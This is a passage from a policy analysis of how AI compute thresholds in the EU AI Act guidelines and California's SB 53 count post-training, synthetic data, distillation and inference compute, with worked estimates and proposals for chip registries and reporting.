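xAI's Grok 4 has the largest reported share of compute used for post-training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, and puts the post-training at about 10^26 FLOP. That alone would reach the American threshold. However, the figure is second-hand, and if the original comparison was of chip time, the number of operations would be several times lower. Ord also notes that Grok 4 does not seem to have improved much as a result, perhaps because reinforcement learning is so inefficient at this scale.

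According to one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers can increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would grow from 1 per cent of pre-training compute to 100 per cent in eight months. Another tenfold increase would then multiply total training compute more than fivefold, so Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that the pace probably couldn't last much more than a year. It expected total training compute to start growing quickly again, and GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but it does not usually publish training compute, so outsiders can't easily check the forecast.

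### When one model teaches another

Synthetic data is training material that a model has produced. A developer might have its best model write a million programs, test them, and train the next model on those that work. Ord explains that this is most useful in mathematics and programming, where software can check the results, but developers can also have a model write essays, edit them heavily and keep the best. He mentions reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of its o1 model to produce training data for o3.

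Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. The student can then reach a level of ability that would otherwise have taken much more compute.

Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example writes a trillion tokens, and a developer trains a student with 40 billion parameters on them:

| Stage | Calculation | Compute |
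|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Writing the data | 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 | 8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Training the student | 6 × (4 × 10^10) × 10^12 | 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP |

Generating the data takes more than three times as much compute as training the student, because the teacher is ten times larger. Training the student uses about a fortieth of the European threshold, although the student benefits from work that far exceeded it. If the teacher belongs to another company, the provider that hosts the student's training never sees the first two stages, because they happened on the other company's chips. That company might have taken the student's developer for an ordinary paying customer.

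A developer can use one teacher for a hundred students. If a regulator added the teacher's full 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training to each student's total, every small model distilled from a large one would fall into the highest category, even though these students are not all as capable as the teacher. But a total that leaves out the teacher's training does not explain why a small model is so good.

The teacher and student can also be the same model. Ord describes a procedure that Google DeepMind used for AlphaGo Zero, its Go-playing program. The program played 25,000 games against itself, using extra computation to search through possible moves. DeepMind then trained it to choose the same moves without the search, and repeated the process with the improved version. Ord calculates that there were about 1,160 such rounds. He thinks a similar procedure might work for language models, though it could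 stall early. If it did work, a regulator would have to decide whether to treat the result as one model trained for a long time or as a thousand successive models.

### What the laws add up

The most detailed counting rules are in the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on how the AI Act applies to general-purpose models. Under these guidelines, developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with several exceptions. California's SB 53 has a much shorter rule, which covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" by the developer.

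| Computation | European guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning by the developer | Counts | Counts |
| Writing private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Writing synthetic data that is publicly available | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher for distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned |
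| Training a reward model | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | Do not count | Not mentioned |

A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. This rule on discarded samples is sensible, because the developer needed all 100 to find the best ten. The same reasoning applies to unsuccessful attempts in reinforcement learning, which the guidelines do not list separately.

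The exception for public data exists because public synthetic text may be impossible to distinguish from other text on the internet, so the Commission can't expect developers to trace the compute used to generate it. As a result, two developers can train identical models on identical data and report different compute totals because one generated the data itself and the other downloaded it.

Distillation has already caused confusion. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says that a distilled model's total includes the compute of the original. The guidelines, however, clearly list the training of the "parent" model among the things a developer need not count, even if the parent is an earlier version of the same model. The law blog's claim may rest on another passage, which treats everything a developer does after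 the large pre-training run as part of one model's life. On that reading, a company that distils its own model might still have the original's obligations for the smaller version, but the guidelines leave this question open.

Developers that continue training existing parameters, or merge several sets of them, have to count the compute used to produce all of those parameters. This has an odd result for a procedure like AlphaGo Zero's, because a developer that keeps improving one language model has to count every round of training, while one that trains a new student model each time can leave out the training of the earlier models.

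The first version of New York's RAISE Act took another approach. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. This avoids adding up two models' compute, because the student's status follows from its teacher's. New York then rewrote the act to match California's law. If the new version also uses California's definition of covered models, the distillation rule is gone, and a distilled model counts only when its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

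The European rules have not changed much since 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are dated 18 July 2025 on their web page, which still offered the original documents in August 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 2026, which is probably a mistake rather than a sign of a new version. The amendment to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 left the duties for general-purpose models on schedule, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The guidelines are not binding. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

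### When another company does the training

Under a separate rule in the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes legally responsible for the result as its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

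The European Commission chose a fraction because the same change takes more compute in a larger model. It expects a modification of this size to alter the risks in ways the original developer could not have foreseen. The new provider has to document only the modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one has it too, and the new provider must notify the Commission.

Few modifications so far use more than a third of the original model's training compute, as the Commission acknowledges. By DeepSeek's own figures, turning V3 into R1 took only 5 per cent more chip time. If an outside company had done this, it would have made one of the best-known reasoning models of 2025 without becoming its provider under this rule. The criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could decide such a case differently, but only if it knew about the modification.

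### One model under different counting rules

If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data, its total exceeds 10^26 FLOP only when all three count.

| Counting rule | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only, as in most published estimates | 7 × 10^25 FLOP | No |
| SB 53, if synthetic data does not count | 9 × 10^25 FLOP | No |
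| SB 53, if synthetic data counts as part of training | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes |
| European guidelines, public synthetic data | 9 × 10^25 FLOP | No |
| European guidelines, private synthetic data | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes |

In California, the developer's duties depend on whether generating training data counts as part of the "original training run". The definition leaves this unclear, so a developer could reasonably argue that it comes before the run and a regulator that it is part of it. The result should be the same in New York if the rewritten act copies the whole definition.

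The model is far above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP whichever items count. But the same problem arises for a model a tenth of the size. Its total is above the threshold, at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, if the developer kept the synthetic data private, and below it, at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, if the data came from a public collection.

The result also changes if a second company does the reinforcement learning. The threshold for becoming the provider is a third of 7 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 2.3 × 10^25, so a company that adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP does not become the provider. If it also uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to generate private synthetic data for that training, its total is 4 × 10^25 FLOP and it becomes the provider.

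The guidelines allow an error of 30 per cent in the developer's estimate. If a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith, the true figure may be as high as 1.17 × 10^25. This margin is larger than the disputed item in this example. Such a margin is probably unavoidable for an estimate made before training starts, but it means officials should treat totals close to a threshold as undecided.

### Who could check the sum

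Only the developer has full information on which model each job belonged to, how many attempts were discarded and where the data came from. Under the AI Act, it must report its compute estimate to the Commission to two significant figures and explain its method. It must also keep technical documentation, including the computing resources and energy used, and provide it to the Commission's AI Office on request. These rules give officials a useful right to see the records, but officials still rely on the developer to write them.

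A cloud provider can use its billing records to set an upper limit on a developer's total compute, and it can probably recognise the pre-training run. But it cannot easily tell how much of the rest went to serving customers, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data. It also cannot know whether the teacher model's outputs were used to train a student model hosted by another provider.

Even complete measurements would not settle whether some compute counts, because the rule depends on what the developer intended. The European count covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment. Suppose a company answers customers' questions for six months and then trains its next model on the best answers. The chips did the same work whether or not the company planned this from the start. Failed experiments raise a similar problem, because their compute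 counts if it produced training data but not if the staff only learned something from it.

Inspectors could test a developer's account by repeating some of the work. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying international agreements on AI. Three would have inspectors rerun declared workloads, and four would use cryptographic proofs that a training run took place as described. With a saved copy of the model and the attempts it learned from, an inspector could repeat one update and see whether the result matches. Discarded attempts are harder to check because they leave no trace in the finished model. If nine out of ten attempts were discarded and left out of the records, every update will still match, but the declared compute total will be far too low.

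### A separate threshold for post-training

Regulators could stop relying on a single compute total. Ord suggests covering models with more than 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, as well as models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if developers have post-trained them to use a lot of computation when answering. He concedes that this would make the rules more complicated and the boundary less clear.

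A threshold for the amount of post-training alone would be simpler, but DeepSeek's figures suggest that it would work badly. Even if DeepSeek's chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 147,000 chip-hours would come to only about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. A threshold low enough to catch R1 would also catch a lot of ordinary fine-tuning. Ord's rule would have caught R1 more easily, because pre-training V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

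The drawback of Ord's rule is that reasoning models are no longer unusual. If most new commercial models have had this kind of post-training, the lower figure becomes the real threshold, a hundred times below the one in the state laws. A legislature might want a threshold that low, but it should choose it openly. It would also have to say how much post-training is enough to trigger the lower threshold, or developers and officials will argue about that instead of total compute.

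A relative rule may be more practical for updates. A regulator could require a new report whenever a developer has added, say, a tenth of the original training compute since its last report. In the earlier example, where a model gains 8 × 10^24 FLOP every three months, the developer would have to report every update. This rule would not catch every jump in ability, as R1 shows, but it would keep a model's description up to date while its developer continues to train it.

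### Records that an outsider can compare

Developers could help under any of these rules by reporting the compute used for pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data separately, rather than as one total, and by naming any teacher models. Officials in California and Europe could then each add up the items their own law covers. Separate figures would also make companies easier to compare, since nobody now knows what their totals include.

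Developers would have to keep these records during the work to make them checkable. For each large job, they could record the model it served, the number of chips and hours, the number of attempts generated and the number used. Developers need most of this information to manage their own budgets, so the extra cost should be small, and a regulator could limit the duty to companies that already train models near a threshold. The duty would have to continue after a model's release, since the European guidelines already expect developers to monitor their compute throughout a model's life.

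An official could compare these entries with the provider's bills. If a developer paid for 100 million chip-hours and its records account for only 60 million, the official can ask about the rest without classifying any jobs. The bills would not show whether the developer assigned each job to the right model, but a large omission would be hard to hide. A developer that owns its data centres has no such bills, so the official would have to compare its records with its chip purchases and electricity use.

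## Dealing with compute spent when a model is used

A complete record of a model's training omits the compute people later use to run it. This mattered little for compute thresholds when models answered straight away. Developers now sell models that can use far more compute on hard questions than on easy ones, so the same model can perform at different levels without any change in its training compute. Serving customers also occupies so many chips that officials searching for large amounts of computation will find a lot of inference.

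### How extra computation improves an answer

Inference scaling means using more compute to answer the same question. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes a sequential form from a parallel one. In the sequential form, the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which lets it split the problem into steps and correct its mistakes. Generating 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about a hundred times as much compute as generating a 100-token reply.

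In the parallel form, the model makes many separate attempts and something selects the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1 per cent, 100 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one correct answer, and 300 attempts give 95 per cent. If only one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, 1,000 attempts give a 1 per cent chance. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that the selector always recognises a correct answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore concludes that repeated attempts are most valuable when their variety and the quality of selection improve together. Software can test a computer program in moments, but checking a plan for a laboratory experiment takes longer.

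Where no checker exists, the system can take a majority vote among its answers. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) reports a test in which a model with 3 billion parameters attempted each of a set of grade-school mathematics problems eight times. The most common answer was right 84 per cent of the time, which matched OpenAI's larger GPT-4o mini at a lower cost. Voting helps only if the model gets the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

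A third method gives many copies of a model different jobs. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a system for solving visual puzzles in which some copies propose possible rules, others combine the proposals, and an ordinary program applies the result and checks it against the puzzle's examples. Adding copies that explored new ideas appeared to help more than adding attempts at the later stage. Another company can supply the software that coordinates the copies, months after the model's developer has reported its training compute.

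### Inference in deployment and inference in training

Toby Ord's argument about thresholds depends on where the extra compute goes. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Forethought's version of his paper, distinguishes inference during deployment from inference during training.

Extra inference during deployment improves a model's answers without changing the model. By Ord's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in inference improves performance about as much as a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in pre-training. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) FLOP, or almost 10^27, but its training compute would still be a tenth of the European threshold.

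High running costs also give governments some protection. If every task takes a hundred times as much inference, a company's chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks at once, so a powerful new model spreads more slowly. Thieves who copied its parameters would still have to pay for the chips to run it. Ord thinks the first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers do, which would give researchers and governments time to study the systems.

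When a developer uses inference during training, it pays for the extra computation once, and the new model can then answer directly. For example, AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned from its own searches, played at roughly the level of a human professional even without searching, with an estimated Elo rating of 3,055. Search raised its rating to 5,185, far above the best humans.

A law can count this second kind of inference, as the European guidelines partly do, and good synthetic data may lead developers to return to larger pre-training runs. Training thresholds would then work better than they do now. Inference in deployment is a greater threat to these thresholds, although Ord describes the size of the threat differently in the two versions of his paper. In one he writes that it would "derail" governance by training thresholds, and in the other only that it could "potentially undermine"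 it.

### The exchange rate between training and inference

In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated that a developer could use a tenth of the training compute and keep about the same performance by using ten to a hundred times as much inference compute. Ord and later writers rely on this estimate.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026) checked this estimate against public test results in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a MIRI fellowship project that does not necessarily represent the institute's views. The clearest comparison uses GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70 per cent, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens for the test, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 25), but the two token counts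 differ by a factor of 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures fall within the older estimate's range.

The number of operations rises by a smaller factor than the number of tokens, because a model trained with less compute is usually smaller. If a developer cuts training compute tenfold and shrinks the model and its training data in equal proportion, the model has about a third as many parameters. Fourteen times as many tokens then take only about 4.5 times as many operations.

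But extra inference eventually stops helping. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores levelled off in every period, and the run that used the most tokens often did not score highest. Models trained with more compute also did better at every inference budget. A developer can therefore replace only some training with inference.

The exchange rate also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the larger of which took nine times as much training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much from additional tokens. On tau2-bench, the smaller one gained more, perhaps because the tasks were easy enough for it. These estimates come from only two reasoning settings per model, so the exact ratios are uncertain. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a theoretical analysis, similarly finds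 that inference is a better use of compute than training when the task is easy enough and the system has a good way of scoring answers, and that this advantage shrinks as tasks get harder.

### Can a 10^24 model do the work of a 10^26 one?

Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that the saving could be a hundredfold rather than tenfold. He writes that an ability that requires 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass "may require only" 10^24 if the model makes repeated attempts, reasons for longer or combines many outputs. He gives no experiment or calculation to support these two numbers.

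The published exchange rates suggest what such a substitution would cost. Suppose both developers use 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a given training budget, so that the smaller model has about 90 billion parameters and the larger one 900 billion. Suppose also that an ordinary answer is 1,000 tokens long, the chips run at 10 per cent of their peak speed when generating text, and an H100 costs $2 an hour. The larger model's answer then costs about one cent, and the smaller model's a tenth of a cent before any extra inference.

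| Exchange rate | Extra inference for a tenfold training cut | Extra inference for a hundredfold cut | Cost per answer after the hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson | 10 to 100 times | 100 to 10,000 times | $0.10 to $10 |
| Ord's rule of thumb | 27 times | 720 times | $0.72 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, stated rate | 25 times | 630 times | $0.63 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, token counts | 14 times | 200 times | $0.20 |

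By the three middle estimates, an answer from the smaller model uses 20 to 70 times as much compute as one from the larger model. Someone with a thousand important questions could easily manage this, though a company serving a billion users could not. At 200 times the normal inference, the smaller model would have to give about 3 billion answers before its extra running compute exceeded the training compute saved. This should concern a regulator worried about weapons, because a malicious user may need only a few good answers.

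It is less certain that the answers would be good enough. The figures in the last two rows come from squaring a rate measured over one tenfold step on one test, and the smaller model may reach its limit before it completes the second step. The substitution is most plausible for mathematics and programming problems that the smaller model occasionally solves and software can check, and least plausible for long, difficult tasks, where the larger model seems to gain more from each token.

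The evidence doesn't refute Ansari either. Ruiloba Portilla's analysis covers single runs with more tokens and leaves out repeated attempts with filtering, one of the methods Ansari has in mind. Ord points to OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as the small reasoning model o1-mini on a set of visual puzzles without reaching a plateau. But o3 was a different model with different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inference. The evidence reasonably supports a tenfold saving in training compute on some tests. Regulators should also test for a hundredfold saving, though nobody has yet shown one across a broad range of tasks.

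Cost will probably not remain much of an obstacle. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of tests falls by a median factor of 73 a year, or by a factor of 27 using a weighted average that leaves out one outlying group. At those rates, a $10 answer would cost between 14 and 37 cents a year later. Developers also adapt their models to heavy use. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that a developer who plans for repeated attempts should train a smaller model on more data than they would under the usual rule, which makes each attempt cheaper.

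### When every large service looks like training

Inference causes a separate problem for officials searching for undeclared training. Suppose a company serves customers with 100,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, so they pass 10^24 operations in about seven hours and 10^26 in about 29 days. The fleet's speed is also 37 times the cut-off for a 10^26 rule, so the fleet fails both tests that Seferis and Fist propose.

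The largest services are much bigger than this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. If half of that capacity served customers, it would equal about 870,000 H100s.

| Serving fleet | Share of peak speed | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
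|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100 chips | 40 per cent | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 100,000 H100 chips | 10 per cent | 28 hours | 116 days |
| 870,000 H100 equivalents | 40 per cent | 48 minutes | 3.3 days |
| 870,000 H100 equivalents | 10 per cent | 3.2 hours | 13 days |

A test on total operations therefore flags every large service, including those that train nothing. It produces a list of big AI companies, which is already public information. The list would also be long. Epoch AI finds that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so many other organisations operate large fleets of AI chips.

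Alarms that are always on also make real training harder to notice. A tenth of the 100,000-chip fleet could reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, and customer demand can easily vary by a tenth from month to month.

The classifiers and power meters described earlier could help with this, as long as training and inference continue to look different. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the two may become harder to tell apart as their designs converge. It also mentions a possible alternative, FlexHEG, a secure hardware design that could let an operator prove that its chips had not performed certain operations. A company could then show that the chips serving its models had done no training, but the design is still at an early stage.

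### How companies divide their compute

An official also needs to know how much compute normally goes to each use. Public figures cover only a few companies, and most of these figures measure spending instead of computing operations.

| Company and period | Research, training and internal use | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60 per cent | 40 per cent |
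| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 66 per cent | At most 27 per cent, plus up to 7 per cent for free access |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 79 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 95 per cent | 5 per cent |

The row for Anthropic in 2026 comes from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which analysed the registration statement the company filed in October for its IPO. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in six months, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared resource and does not explain how it allocates the costs, so outsiders can't check this split. The rows for Anthropic in 2025 and for the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are calculated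 from spending figures collected by Epoch AI, whose Anthropic figures are partly based on press reports of projections.

These companies do not fit the common belief that inference uses most AI compute. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite inference shares of 60 per cent for Google from 2019 to 2021 and 65 per cent for a Meta language model in 2022. Those are shares of energy, not compute, and Google's covers all its machine learning, so they are weak evidence about a frontier developer in 2026.

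The final training runs that produce released models make up only a small part of companies' research compute spending. Epoch AI puts the share at 9.6 per cent for OpenAI in 2024 (roughly $480 million), 12.3 per cent for Z.ai and 22.6 per cent for MiniMax. The rest paid for work such as experiments and unreleased models. An official who subtracts the cost of serving models from a company's whole compute bill is therefore still far from knowing how much compute went into any one model.

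### Reports from large operators

One fix is to require large operators to report how much compute they use for inference. None of the threshold schemes Ansari compares includes such a requirement. They include the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and the voluntary British code, but not the state laws.

Operators already keep many of the necessary records. Ansari reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's Bedrock service and found that all four count the tokens in every request, because they bill for them. They also record reasoning tokens or pass on the model developer's records of them. An operator could report each model's monthly token total, the share used for reasoning, and the largest amounts used by single customers. This would show whether customers were running a supposedly modest model with a thousand times the usual compute.

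Chip counts have become a less reliable measure of inference, because each chip can handle more of it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out multi-step tasks, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

Monitoring how models are used raises a serious privacy objection, because records of individual requests can expose what ordinary people asked, whereas a record of a training run concerns one company's project. Monthly totals avoid most of this problem, but officials can learn little from them about what the compute was used for. A customer who uses a billion tokens might be designing a toxin or translating a library of books. If investigators later needed the requests themselves, the provider might no longer have them. OpenAI, for instance, keeps its abuse-monitoring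 logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to keep none.

Reporting also depends on an honest operator. Ansari rates fifteen of his twenty mechanisms as ready, meaning that a major provider already uses the underlying technology, but finds none adequate against a state with advanced capabilities that runs the model itself. People who download an open model and run it on their own chips have no operator to report them.

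### Limits on inference per model

A regulator could instead limit how much inference anyone may use with a given model. Providers already cap how many tokens a customer can use per minute, so they could enforce a limit for large customers. Such a limit might suit a model that is safe with ordinary amounts of inference but comes close to a dangerous ability with very large amounts.

The official would have to decide what the limit applies to. A limit on each answer restricts long reasoning but not repeated attempts, since every attempt can be short. A limit on each customer covers both, but requires the provider to recognise when several accounts have the same owner, which is the identity problem again. Any limit low enough to stop the hundredfold substitution would also affect mathematicians and software companies with good reasons to pay for long computations.

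Ord has a more basic objection to including inference in a threshold. Current rules regulate dangerous objects, and a developer knows whether its model is above the threshold. With a combined measure such as his rule of thumb, the same 10^24 model counts as 10^24 for one user and as more than 10^26 for another who uses a thousand times the inference. The rules would then apply to particular uses of a model, which the developer may not control and cannot know in advance.

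### Tests at high inference budgets

Evaluators could measure what a model can do with large amounts of inference compute, instead of tracking its usage. They would run the same dangerous-capability test with the normal amount of compute and then with 10, 100 and 1,000 times as much, using both long reasoning and repeated attempts. If the score levels off, the plateau is a reasonable estimate of the model's limit with current methods. If the score is still rising at the highest amount tested, the last score is only a lower bound on that limit.

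Cost is not a good reason to refuse. In the earlier example, each of the larger model's answers costs about one cent, so asking 500 questions at 1,000 times the usual inference compute would cost about $5,000, compared with around $140 million to rent the chips to train it. Tests in which agents work for days would cost much more, but still little compared with training.

The results will go out of date, though. Ord notes that getting past a plateau takes research, and that companies are making rapid progress on it. Ruiloba Portilla found that the number of tokens at which scores peak has generally grown over time. A regulator would therefore need new tests when better methods appear, even if the model has not changed. Ansari adds that companies' published evaluations only describe what the companies did and are not independent proof, so someone outside the company should run at least some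 of the tests.

Evaluation is the most promising of these fixes because it measures a model's abilities directly. It still requires a rule for choosing which models to test, and a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exclude the model trained with 10^24 FLOP that caused the concern.

### Training thresholds with a margin for inference

Ruiloba Portilla examined whether training thresholds are still worth having, using the example of an international agreement proposed by MIRI. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and oversight above 10^22, and prohibit post-training above 10^23. He concludes, with some qualification, that thresholds are still worthwhile. Models with more training compute perform better at any inference budget, so a limit on training still restricts what people can achieve with inference. He recommends allowing for the possible gain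 from inference when setting the thresholds, but does not say by how much.

How much training compute inference can replace determines roughly how far the threshold for a prohibition must be lowered. If inference can replace a factor of ten, a prohibition meant to block the abilities of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has to start at 10^23. If it can replace a factor of a hundred, the prohibition has to start at 10^22, where MIRI's agreement would otherwise only require approval. In a detection scheme like that of Seferis and Fist, the speed cut-off for a 10^23 rule is about that of three H100 chips. Lowering the threshold this way is therefore feasible only under an agreement that already tracks almost every AI chip, as MIRI's would.

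A smaller margin is easier to justify for a disclosure law. Lowering an American threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would cover cases where inference compute replaces a tenfold increase in training compute, and it would match the European figure. Ruiloba Portilla warns that his exchange rate reflects a single point in time and rests on sparse data, mostly from science and other questions with checkable answers. He also warns that most compute totals for closed models are outside estimates. Regulators would have to repeat the measurement as new models appear.

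His conclusion is less reassuring about inference used to make training data. Falling costs and smaller models make it easier to produce large amounts of good reasoning to train the next model. Outsiders cannot tell from public test results whether companies are already repeating this cycle, because it happens before release.

### Heavy use inside a company before release

Internal use is the most important case for regulators. A company can run an unreleased model on thousands of chips to write code, design experiments and produce training data for its successor. No customer sees the model, and an official monitoring the chips sees them doing inference, just as they do when serving the public.

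According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic reported that the value of its internal Claude use, at the prices customers pay, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. In April, that value passed the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding payment in shares. Anthropic said it increasingly used Claude to run experiments, generate and process training data, and automate evaluations and safety audits. It described a feedback loop in which each version helps develop the next, and acknowledged that this could pose a considerable safety risk.

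The 250-fold increase is in value at list prices, so the number of operations may have grown at a different rate. The figures also do not separate released versions of Claude from unreleased ones. But they show that internal inference is now a large activity at a leading developer, and this use does not appear on any customer's bill.

Most of the compute spent using existing models to help develop new ones may never be counted as training compute. Under the European guidelines, generating private training data counts towards the new model's total, but using an old model to write software or analyse an experiment probably does not. A company could therefore use an enormous amount of inference to discover a better training method and still report a modest total for the resulting model.

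It is unsettled how the law applies to a model before its release. Ord argues that the European threshold triggers oversight only once a company deploys its model, so a company could make its best model far more capable without anyone outside knowing. Ansari cites a legal analysis by Matteo Pistillo, which finds that the AI Act does cover systems used internally, with narrow exceptions. But Ansari adds that nobody has properly worked out what the duties mean for inference inside a company, so even if Pistillo is right, an official would not know what to ask for.

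Ord suggests requiring companies to disclose their current capabilities and their immediate plans for greater ones. A regulator could make this more specific by requiring companies to evaluate a new model before using it heavily for internal work, and to report regularly how much inference they use for AI research. Developers will object that this reveals commercial secrets, so the reports might have to stay confidential. Developers and officials could also disagree about what counts as research, since a company may use the same model to fix a billing system and to improve a training program.

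An outsider would also struggle to confirm the figures. A company that runs all its work on one fleet can switch chips between serving customers and doing research from hour to hour, and it labels each job itself. Audited records of compute use would at least ensure that the categories add up to the company's total chip-hours.

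## Tracking chips and whole fleets instead of single runs

To check that a company's categories of compute add up, an auditor needs the correct total, which depends on how many chips the company has. Many proposals would therefore have officials account for the chips instead of trying to recognise each training run. Officials who know where the chips are can work out the most compute each owner could have used, without linking jobs across sites or deciding which ones were training.

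Koopmanschap and Barten divide this work into three tasks: bringing newly made chips under control, finding existing chips in unknown places, and making sure that nobody uses monitored chips for something forbidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, officials have to look for smaller sites, which look like ordinary buildings.

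### Chip registries

A chip registry is an official record of who holds which AI chips and where. A national agency or an international body could run it, and manufacturers and sellers would report every transfer. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations*, researchers from OpenAI and several universities proposed a global registry in February 2024 that would give each chip a unique identifier, which could help limit smuggling. Seven of the eight international proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations.

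New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only three companies make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could record each chip as it leaves. If inspectors couldn't track a factory's output, governments could stop its production.

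Chips already sold are much harder to register. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the chips, although it was not meant to include small sites.

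A registry has to be almost complete to rule out a secret run. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s, or 0.14 per cent of 20.2 million chips. A registry that covered 99 per cent of the chips would miss about 200,000, enough for seven such runs if they were as fast as H100s and one owner held them all. In practice many owners would hold the missing chips, which makes the gap less alarming. A registry with gaps of this size would still be useful for a disclosure law, which mainly concerns large companies.

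### Registering clusters above a limit

Governments could instead require owners to register only clusters above a certain size. Executive Order 14110 contained an early rule of this kind. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, it required cloud providers to report clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations per second and 100 Gbit/s of networking. The computing threshold equals the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s.

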